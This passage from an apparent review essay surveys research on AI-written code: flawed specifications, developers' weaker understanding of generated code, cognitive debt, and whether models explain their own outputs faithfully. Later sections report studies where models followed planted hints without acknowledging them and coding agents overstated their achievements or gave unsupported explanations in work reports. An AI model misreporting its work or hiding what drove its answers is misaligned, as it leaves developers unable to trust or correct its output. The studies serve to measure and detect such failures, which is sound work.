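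The same thing happens in software if a specification requires good behaviour only for inputs that can never occur. The proof is valid and the checker accepts it, but the program may do anything on the inputs it actually receives.

### Who would notice the gap?

Most people who read the sorting example see the problem quickly, but they know to look for one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well programmers do without a warning.

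The assertions in this study were single lines of Python that state what must be true of a function's result. The researchers took 26 short functions and paired each with two assertions written by older OpenAI models, one right and one wrong. An assertion counted as wrong if it would reject at least one correct result. Some assertions came with an English comment, either accurate or inaccurate. Each of 86 programmers then judged ten assertions, assuming the functions were correct, and said how confident they were.

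| | Right assertions | Wrong assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately | 74% | 49% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | about 4 | about 4 |

When assertions were wrong, the programmers did no better than chance, and they were just as confident as they were about correct ones.

An example from the paper shows how such a line can slip past a reader. A function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. An LLM wrote an assertion equivalent to this one, where `answer` is what the function returned:

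```
if answer:
    assert any(x != y and abs(x - y) < threshold
               for x in numbers for y in numbers)
```

If the answer is yes, the assertion requires the list to contain two different numbers that are closer together than the threshold. The correct answer for the list `[2.0, 2.0]` is yes, but the assertion rejects it because it ignores pairs of equal numbers. The LLM should have checked that the positions in the list differ, not the values. The assertion also checks nothing when the answer is no, so a function that always answers no would pass, like the sorting program that returns an empty list.

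Comments in English didn't help overall. Poor comments made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no comment did. Ten other developers, who explained their reasoning aloud, often compared the assertion with the documentation phrase by phrase. This works badly when each phrase looks right but the code combines them incorrectly.

The programmers were somewhat better at noticing how much an assertion left out. The researchers measured this by planting bugs in the functions and counting how many each assertion caught. The programmers' ratings rose with that count, but the correlation was weak, at 0.18. The same technique could help people who write specifications. A tool can try a specification on many deliberately broken programs, and anyone who saw that a sorting specification had accepted the empty list as output would know what to fix.

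The study used tiny functions and an online survey, and engineers who write specifications for a living would probably do better. But even specialists often make this kind of mistake. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with an English description and a human-written formal specification. An AI system has to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the human-written one, then write a program and prove that it meets the human-written specification. When the benchmark came out, the best system completed one problem.

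*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude Code and two other agents on the CLEVER benchmark. The agents completed up to 59 problems under the benchmark's own rules. The main obstacle was the reference specifications, since 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong. Many were too loose, for example because they didn't define what should happen on unusual inputs. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all. On problems with sound specifications, the agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

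In this case, people wrote the faulty specifications and agents noticed the faults, which counts against the view that a person must find them. Claude Code also wrote acceptable specifications of its own for 159 of the 161 problems, although this figure relies on the agents' judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected.

Agents aren't reliable at this either. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which LLMs wrote specifications for Rust programs. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs and others rejected right ones, and LLMs acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures. The tasks were too different to compare this fairly with the 49% that programmers missed. In another study they cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The checker accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% of them meant the same as the original.

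Several projects therefore leave the specification to people and the proofs to agents. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through 1,595 sessions to build proofs for parts of a library that unpacks compressed files, while people kept the final say over the specifications and the models. DeepMind's agent for writing specifications also worked under human guidance. This division of labour makes sense, but Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that a person's approval is weak protection if the person only reads the specification and agrees.

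In 13 of the CLEVER problems, the person and the agent wrote down different meanings of the English description, and both were reasonable. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of a problem, the number of problems where it matched the reference rose only from 61 to 65, out of the 80 with sound specifications. An agent can notice that "over 100" might or might not include an order of exactly 100, and it can prove a program correct for either reading, but it has to ask the shop owner which one to use.

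## An experiment on how well developers understand code they had generated

Most programs have no machine-checked proof. If an agent writes one of these and later can't repair it, a developer has to find the fault. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people find faults in code they have generated themselves. Their 35 participants wrote one short program by hand, produced another with an LLM, and only read the task for a third. They then searched all three programs for faults the experimenter had planted. They did best on code they had written, somewhat worse on code they had generated, and much worse on code they had never seen.

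### How the experiment worked

The participants were students, university staff and professional developers, all of whom knew at least basic Java. Each of the three tasks required a single method, a named block of code that does one job. The first method removes the line break at the end of a text, the second converts a percentage into a grade, and the third calculates an invoice from the customer type and order size.

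The experiment had a crossover design, in which every participant worked under all three conditions, each time on a different task. A strong programmer therefore improves the results for all three conditions rather than just one. The three tasks can be paired with the three conditions in six ways. The researchers spread participants over all six and varied the order, so that no condition always got the easiest task.

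Participants read the task before learning whether they would have the LLM, so they had little reason to read it less carefully. They believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, and didn't know they would later search for faults. Each program they produced had to pass tests they hadn't seen. For the task they only read, the researchers supplied a program.

The experimenter planted four faults in each program a participant had produced and five in the unseen one, so that nobody could count on a fixed number. There were five kinds, shown here with invented examples:

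| Kind of fault | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | `i < n` | `i < n - 1` |
| Altered condition | `if member` | `if not member` |
| Altered arithmetic | `total - discount` | `total + discount` |
| Exchanged value | `BUSINESS` | `PRIVATE` |
| Altered control flow | `else if` | `if` |

A program with faults like these still compiles, but it crashes or gives wrong results. During the search, participants had only the task, an example of the method in use, and the code to work with.

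The researchers used fault-finding to measure understanding because someone who knows what each line should do will notice when it does something else. They could also use it even though everyone's code was different, since they could plant similar faults in any program and count correct answers without judging explanations. But a participant can also spot a fault without understanding the code, just by remembering that a line used to look different.

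### Thirty seconds lost, ten minutes saved

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found (model estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants searched their own code 20% faster than the generated code, finishing 30 seconds sooner. They also found 11% more faults in their own code (124 versus 112), or about one more for every three participants.

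A quick search that misses faults doesn't show understanding, so Oertel and colleagues combined search time and faults found into one measure, seconds per fault found. They then used a statistical model to allow for differences in task, order and skill. People took about half as long per fault in code they had generated as in unseen code, a very clear difference (p < 0.001). The difference between self-written and generated code is much less certain. The estimated time saving is 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, and the p-value of 0.043 is only just below the usual limit of 0.05.

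Writing the program by hand took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average, against 14 minutes 31 seconds with the LLM. The LLM saved about ten minutes of writing but added 30 seconds to a later search of the program. On these figures, a developer would have to search the program about 20 times to lose the time saved. The missed faults could matter far more than the slower searches, because a wrong line in an invoice program keeps producing wrong invoices until someone notices.

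How participants used the LLM also seemed to matter. Those who relied on it heavily and engaged little with the task took especially long to find each fault. Reliance was measured by the share of lines in the final program that came from the LLM's replies, and low engagement by how much wording participants copied from the task description into their prompts. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, and it can't show that copying made people slower, since those who copy may be weaker or less interested programmers to begin with. Participants who rated themselves as more experienced with LLMs also took longer.

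Many participants could judge roughly how well they understood the programs. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both, 12 rated their own code higher, 18 rated the two equally, and 3 rated the generated code higher. Higher ratings were associated with finding faults faster. Five people said that remembering mistakes they had made while programming helped them work out where to look for faults. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

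### What such small programs can show

A single method fits on a screen, but most of the difficulty in maintaining software comes from how thousands of methods work together. Several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program, which is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

Participants also searched for faults soon after programming, in the same session, so memory played a large part. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own programs and 34% of those in the generated ones. Over a year, developers will forget exact lines, which could shrink the advantage of writing by hand. They may remember for longer why they chose a design, in which case the advantage would persist. Oertel and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

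Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, on their own computer, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Participants talked to it in a chat window and copied the code out of it themselves. The model failed the grade task in all ten trials when given only the description, so some participants probably had to fix its code and may have learned something from that. They would have much less to correct with a leading agent. The researchers point out that a stronger model might also write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand.

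The surprise test may have made the gap look larger than it would be at work, where professional developers usually know that they may have to maintain the code they submit. Oertel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who relied on a memory aid did worse on an unexpected memory test. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers warned people about the test, even though they still had to use the aid.

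The participants were a mixed group recruited through university courses and industry contacts. Those with more years of professional experience tended to find faults slightly more slowly, which is odd and suggests that a few individuals can sway the results in a sample this small.

### Why other experiments give different answers

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss on some questions and none on others. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own program without all of its code in front of them.

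In some questions, students had to pick which of two snippets that did the same thing was in their program. Chatbot users chose correctly 96% of the time and agent users 59%, when guessing would give 50%. Agent users were also worse at saying what a piece of code was for (63% against 86%). But the two groups scored about the same (74% and 75%) at predicting how a given change to the code would affect the website's behavior, which is probably the most important of these skills for maintenance.

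The students then had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. According to Balepur and colleagues, agent users started with better code but understood it less, and these two effects cancelled out.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well developers learned a skill rather than how well they understood a particular program. In the experiment, 52 developers did two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant, which could write the full solution. On a quiz about the library afterwards, the AI group scored 17% lower (p = 0.010), with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

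This is a failure to gain a skill rather than the loss of one a developer already has, but it may still be serious for people early in their careers. The title of *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 novices, summarizes the result as higher performance, lower retention and reduced ownership. Beginners also have trouble understanding LLM-generated code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), they understood it in only 32.5% of 160 tasks, half of which involved incorrect code.

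Experiments in existing codebases found no clear difference in understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a 3,818-line sports web application, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in about half the time and passed 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. Their scores on questions about the codebase were 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it (p = 0.59). The students always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which could have hidden a loss of understanding.

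In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied 21 students who had to add user registration to an online shop with nearly 250 files. On a scale from 0 to 1, those without AI scored 0.62 for comprehension and those with ChatGPT scored 0.59. Scores varied so much within each group that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2 in either direction.

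Sample size is therefore one reason why the findings differ, and another is which code the researchers asked about. In a large existing program, other people wrote nearly all the code, so writing a few more lines by hand teaches a developer little about the rest. Oertel and Balepur and their colleagues asked about code that participants had either written or generated, where writing by hand should matter most. The kind of question matters as well. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a newsletter article from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises an experiment with 69 people in which AI significantly reduced correct answers only to open questions, such as why the participant had implemented something in a certain way.

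People also delegated very different amounts of work to the AI. Balepur and colleagues compared an agent that wrote the code with a chatbot that mostly refused to. In Shen and Tamkin's AI group, only 16 of the 25 people whose screens the researchers could review asked for code. Those who delegated everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code averaged 24%. People who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The two people who generated the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. The groups had between two and seven members, so the ranking is only suggestive.

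Qiao and colleagues similarly found that students with above-average comprehension went back 4.7 times as often as the others to look at code they had just written or inserted. But checking may be a habit of good programmers rather than the cause of their understanding.

Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their students into three types. The eight "AI-steered" developers averaged 0.36 for comprehension, about half the score of the other two types. The researchers used comprehension itself to help assign students to types, so this gap is not strong evidence against heavy reliance on AI. Three of the eight also had no access to AI during the experiment, so reliance on it in the session can't explain their low scores.

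### Cognitive debt

The worry behind these experiments is usually called cognitive debt. The term extends the metaphor of technical debt, which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 to describe the extra work that shipping immature code quickly creates later. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, did much to popularize the term in software with a blog post in February. In the passage that Willison quotes, she describes it as already "gaining traction". According to Oertel and colleagues, Kosmyna and others had used it in 2025 in a study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions.

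In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's loss of shared understanding over time. The main example is a group of students building a product for a course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that nobody could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey takes the idea of shared understanding from Naur, who called it the "theory" of a program. The students had lost that theory or never fully had it.

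Storey separates this from "intent debt", which is a lack of written goals, limits and reasons. If nobody recorded whether the shop owner wanted a discount at exactly 100, that is intent debt. Writing down the answer can fix it, but people may still not understand the program.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) reviews 76 sources by practitioners, who reported harder maintenance and knowledge scattered across teams. These accounts show what developers worry about, but not how common the problem is. The experiments measure individuals over an hour or two, whereas Storey is concerned with teams over months. Tavantzis and colleagues call for research on how cognitive debt builds up over time.

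They define cognitive debt as the gap between what people understand and what their work requires, so a team can reduce it by learning more or by needing to know less. For example, if agents take over debugging, people need less understanding for debugging, and some of the debt disappears without anyone learning anything.

### From less understanding to less automation

The experiments therefore show that people can't hand over software work only if one also assumes that people will have to step in. Oertel and colleagues make this assumption openly because they are interested in what happens when developers push LLM tools beyond their capabilities. The rules barred their participants from using an LLM to search for faults, though most would have asked one for help at work.

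A simple calculation shows what the assumption does. Suppose that generating a program saves a time $s$, that a person later has to step in with probability $p$, and that poor understanding then costs an extra time $c$. Generating the program saves time on average if

$$s > p \times c$$

In the experiment, $s$ was about 10 minutes and $c$ about half a minute, so generating the code would have saved time even if someone always had to step in. In a large system, $c$ might be 10 hours. If $s$ were still 10 minutes, generating would save time only if the probability of having to step in were below 1 in 60. The calculation leaves out any harm the fault does before it is fixed, which can matter much more than working time.

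Better agents reduce $p$, but they may also increase $c$. Developers who rarely debug get less practice, and the cases that reach them will be those too hard for the agents. Researchers who study automation in other fields have long known this problem, and Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging suggests that it could affect programmers. Even so, a high $c$ would make automation more expensive or riskier, but it doesn't mean that agents can't do the work. It is a reason to keep some people trained, as airlines do with pilots.

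If an institution requires a person to be able to explain the code, poor understanding is a problem however good the agents are. But then the obstacle to automation is the institution's rule, and the experiments only show how hard that rule would be to satisfy.

One could also reply that programmers have always maintained code they didn't write, as Goedecke has done with abandoned codebases. Oertel's participants found two-thirds of the faults in a program they had never seen, in about four minutes and without running it. They did considerably better on code they had generated. So a developer who has prompted an LLM and fitted its code into a program starts with an advantage in maintaining it over a colleague who inherits that program.

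Storey accepts that cognitive debt isn't new, but thinks the gap can now grow faster and is harder to notice. Another difference is that perhaps nobody ever understood the generated code. When a person wrote the code, somebody once understood it, and developers who inherit it may be able to ask that person.

An agent can help developers catch up. It can trace how data moves through a program, answer questions at any hour and explain an unfamiliar library. In its account of Shen and Tamkin's study, Anthropic emphasises that the participants with stronger mastery used AI to build their understanding as well as to produce code. Storey has built a tool for this purpose. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes it as a way to follow a path through a program's user needs, design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests stops on the tour and looks for ones that are out of date, while people decide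 what matters and check the connections.

But people who have an assistant that can explain code won't necessarily ask it to. Ten of Qiao's 15 students said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the codebase, and most had used it mainly to generate code. Balepur's students knew they understood less with the agent and still preferred it. Storey warns that if AI writes the documentation as well as the code, a team may only appear to understand its program. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that no study has yet traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

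A first test could use Oertel and colleagues' design. Half of the participants would question an agent about the unseen program for the ten minutes that the LLM saved, then search for faults without the agent. If they found faults about as quickly as people do in their own code, the lost understanding would take little time to recover, at least for a program of that size.

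## Asking a model why: what its explanations of code are worth

Questioning an agent would help those participants only if its answers were right. People who ask why code does something may want to know quite different things, and how far a developer can check the answer depends on which of these they are asking.

### Three questions about a product rating

Suppose the shop's website shows an average rating for each product. One product has two ratings, a 5 and a 4, but the page shows 4 when it should show 4.5. An agent wrote the function that works out the average:

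```
def average_rating(ratings):
    total = 0
    for r in ratings:
        total = total + r
    return total // len(ratings)
```

The developer might ask what in the code makes it behave this way. The agent replies that `//` divides and drops the fraction, while `/` would keep it. To check, the developer replaces `//` with `/`, runs the function on the same ratings and gets 4.5. This kind of check would also expose a wrong answer. If the agent had said the loop skipped the last rating, the developer could print `total`, see 9, and rule that out.

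The developer might instead ask why the agent chose this design over others, and the agent might reply that the page only has room for whole stars. The developer can check this by looking at the page. But the function returns 4 whether the agent took the stars into account or never considered decimals, so running it can't show that the stars were the reason.

Or the developer might ask what computation inside the model produced `//`. The model may have followed a pattern that is common in its training data, or copied one from another file in the project. Altering the function can't show which happened either, because both processes could have produced the same two characters.

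These are questions about behaviour, design and origin, and the model's opacity is a serious obstacle only to answering those about origin. Developers can answer questions about behaviour from the code, without the model's help. The reason for a design may be in the owner's request or a record of decisions, though it often isn't in the code or a proof about it. Step 2 of the argument, that someone must be able to say why a program behaves as it does, clearly covers behaviour and often covers design. It is much less clear that someone who maintains a program needs to know about its origin.

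### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known evidence that a model can misdescribe its own computation comes from simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

They found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a number near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer.

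When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the trace for this conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right. Its explanations imitate the ones people wrote in its training data, so they may not describe how the model itself adds.

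The tracing worked roughly like this:

1. A single neuron in a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. It had 30 million "features", each of which is active on few inputs and often corresponds to one recognisable concept.
2. They worked out what each feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
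3. For one output, such as 95, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the answer. Removing the weak links left a diagram of the main paths.
4. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

In one of these tests, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year was 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active here too, although nobody had asked for a sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

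This is the same kind of check as replacing `//` with `/`, except that the researchers altered the model rather than its output. It is further evidence against step 3 of the argument, that nobody can inspect the process behind AI-written code. But the method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Their substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and it left out the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words, although researchers have since begun to trace that too. Each diagram covers a single word or fragment of output, and a program may contain thousands.

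The model's written reasoning was sometimes accurate. When it had to work out the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it computed the root of 64, as it had written. It could not compute the cosine of 23,423, and in one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit.

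### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can detect this sort of backwards reasoning without looking inside the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether that reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes their experiment and repeats it on other models. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it.

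In Chen's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length was not a sign of faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now long out of date. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 questions with hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint than smaller ones.

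It would be a mistake to read this as progress since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's version. Young's hints were more explicit, and the LLM that judged the reasoning probably applied a looser standard. A different way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall. The differences between hints are more informative:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
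|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge the two kinds of social pressure. Developers apply similar pressure whenever they tell an agent where they think a bug is. If the agent agrees, its explanation may not show that it was following their suggestion, so it would be safer to ask without suggesting a location.

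It also matters which text people read. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A final answer may leave out the hint simply because it is short, but a company that keeps only final answers will lose most of this evidence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary benchmark questions with no planted hints, though less in models built to reason at length. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker in a simulator that could calculate a reference action for every decision. The main problem was that the agents' decisions didn't always follow from their reasoning. Anthropic's Haiku model misapplied a rule it had just stated in 13.9% of decisions,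 nearly always by playing too cautiously. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut this to 6.8%. Anyone reading the reasoning can catch this kind of mismatch by applying the stated rule themselves.

These experiments show that a model's fluent reasoning can omit what decided its answer. None of them used code or tested the strongest closed models of late 2026, so the rates they found are weak evidence of how often today's coding agents misreport where a line of code came from.

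### What coding agents report about their own work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence on whether coding agents describe their work accurately. The researchers compared each claim in agents' reports to real developers with the record of what the agent had done, and counted it as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or didn't support it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A typical report made about six claims that the researchers could judge, so a report with one unfaithful claim could still be mostly right.

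In one case a developer's program kept failing because some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to use them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment, which the agent found only after the developer challenged it. The agent's claim was about behaviour, so running the program was enough to refute it.

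Such checks are less informative when they change several things at once. In another case, an app played no sound, and the final report stated as fact that one function produced a silent audio stream. The only evidence was another agent's suggestion that this might be happening. Bypassing that part of the program later brought the sound back, but the bypass also avoided several other components, any of which could have been at fault. Replacing `//` with `/` is a better test because it changes only one thing.

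Yang and colleagues examined 339 unfaithful claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work and passing real tests. Only 12% were faulty technical explanations, such as the one about the silent stream. This figure probably understates the problem with explanations, because false reasons would seldom have entered the collection. Users can see that a program still fails, but they can rarely prove that an agent has given a false reason for a design.

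Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, reported a much lower figure. They compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by agents with the code changes and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. Among the mismatches they classified by hand, the most common type was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. But their automatic score relied only on broad signs, such as whether a description that mentioned tests came with changes to test files, and it missed nearly half of the serious mismatches that people found in a sample. The researchers also counted partial mismatches as acceptable, and the study covers older agents. Its 1.7% is best read as a rate of glaring errors, and the 37% as the share of reports with any detectable error.

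Yang's figure is based on reports from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and these early adopters may not be typical. It also depends on one researcher's labelling of the claims, which another researcher checked.

People don't have to do all this checking themselves. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they asked the same model without guidance on what to look for, it caught 60%. This is good evidence for automation, since one agent can expose many of another's false reports. But the detector needs a record to compare each claim with, and an agent's log shows the commands it ran and the files it changed, not what went on inside the model.

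### Whether explanations help people find faults

Even an accurate explanation may not help a developer spot a mistake. Kaufman and Murali tested English comments on assertions and found no overall benefit. The poor comments raised programmers' confidence, and some of them differed only slightly from the code. One described a list of the elements that two lists have in common, but added that each element must appear exactly once in both lists, which the assertion didn't require. A developer who reads the comment first may then misread the code as including that condition.

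Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, gave 34 people real code changes with an AI's advice to accept or reject them. The advice came alone, with review comments, or with comments and explanations attached to the relevant lines. Participants trusted the AI most when they had both comments and explanations (3.99 out of 5), but they followed its advice most often when they had comments without explanations (89% of the time). Perhaps the extra detail gave them more to disagree with. The study didn't test whether participants noticed bad advice, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

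Research on other decision aids suggests that it may not have been. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. People over-relied on the AI less when they had to work on the problem before seeing its answer, but this took more effort. With the rating function, the developer would do this by looking for the fault before asking the agent about it.

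How carefully developers read code may matter as much as what the agent writes. In the survey of 116 people in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, those who read generated code more carefully were much less likely to accept confident answers with little inspection (a correlation of −0.62). Only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and all but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. These are self-reports, so the correlation may partly reflect people describing themselves as careful in both answers. Reading also has limits. In interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 of 20 developers said that AI code can be valid and still contain subtle bugs that are hard to spot by simple inspection.

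Reviewers who work with agents want more explanation of a particular kind. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what makes large agent-written changes hard to review. The participants grouped their difficulties and voted on how serious they were. Trust problems received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous".

Many of their complaints concerned design. Agents presented solutions without giving their reasons, alternatives or assumptions. Participants also objected that agents presented every part of a change with the same confidence, so a reviewer couldn't tell which parts needed the most attention. An agent might also present a solution confidently, then reverse completely when a reviewer challenged it.

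This last complaint makes asking again a poor check. If the developer suggests that ratings should have decimals, the agent may agree and apologise. It might have agreed just as readily if the developer had praised the whole numbers, so neither reply is good evidence of why it wrote `//`.

Heander and colleagues worked with participants to design a review tool that would link each part of a change to the matching parts of the request and the agent's reasoning, and use a second LLM to flag risky code. Of 43 developers who watched a demonstration, 67% thought the tool would help them judge whether a change was trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that the second LLM is as opaque as the first, and want its verdicts used only to direct the reviewer's attention.

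### People invent reasons too

One reply is that people don't reliably know why they do things either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about position, nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations often give a plausible reason instead of observing their own thinking. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something similar about the carried 1.

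The comparison with programmers is a good answer to anyone who refuses to use a model's code until the model can report its own computation faithfully, since nobody demands that of programmers. But it doesn't make a model's explanations more reliable, and it is equally a reason to be wary of programmers' explanations.

People also have some advantages over models in explaining their code. A programmer can report that the owner asked for whole stars at a meeting, and the owner can confirm it. Choosing a design after a long discussion also differs from picking stockings, and people may remember the discussion well. Colleagues learn over the years which parts of a person's work to trust, whereas Heander and colleagues describe an LLM's competence as uneven and hard to learn. However, agents can leave a complete log of the files they opened and the commands they ran, which few programmers do.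 A log showing that the agent read an older file full of `//` just before it wrote the function is better evidence than the agent's own account.

The comparison therefore shows that it is unreasonable to demand perfect self-knowledge. It doesn't meet the demand for a reason that others can check, or identify anyone who would bear the consequences if that reason is false.

### Writing the reasons down first

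A more practical response is to record the reasons for a design before the agent writes any code. *The Case for Vibe Modeling* (Chakraborty, Mittermaier and Michael, 2026) proposes a light, readable model of the program, such as a diagram, that sits between the conversation with the LLM and the code. It would contain the program's intent, limits, assumptions and reasons, and developers could review it and keep each version.

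For the shop, one entry might state that the owner wants whole stars, rounded down, because the page has no room for halves. Since the entry existed before the code, nobody could have invented it to defend the code. The developer could also see at once that 4 was intended or, if the entry asked for decimals, that `//` was a mistake.

The direct evidence for the proposal is thin. Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed 17 students about imagined scenarios, and none of the students used such a model to build anything. Only seven answered the questions about how useful it would be, and six of them rated it above 60 on a scale from 1 to 101 for understanding generated code.

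*Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) describes early work on writing the reasons AI agents give for their code in Lean, so that software can analyse them and turn them into a checklist for the engineer. This could expose a gap in the reasoning or an assumption nobody had confirmed, but it couldn't show that the agent wrote the code for those reasons.

Records made in advance provide a justification and can also show who made a decision, which a customer or a court may want to know. They don't cover choices that nobody anticipated, and even a small function contains many of those. If the agent fills the gaps afterwards, its entries are no better than any other explanation it gives. An agent may also depart from its recorded reasons, as Wang's poker players departed from their own rules, so someone still has to compare the code with the record.

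*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* warns that developers who sign off on such records may have to answer for results they had no real chance to prevent if an agent works through more steps than they could realistically inspect. The paper recommends logs of reasons and well-placed points for human approval, but notes that a rushed approval doesn't give the developer real control.

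### Explanations that predict

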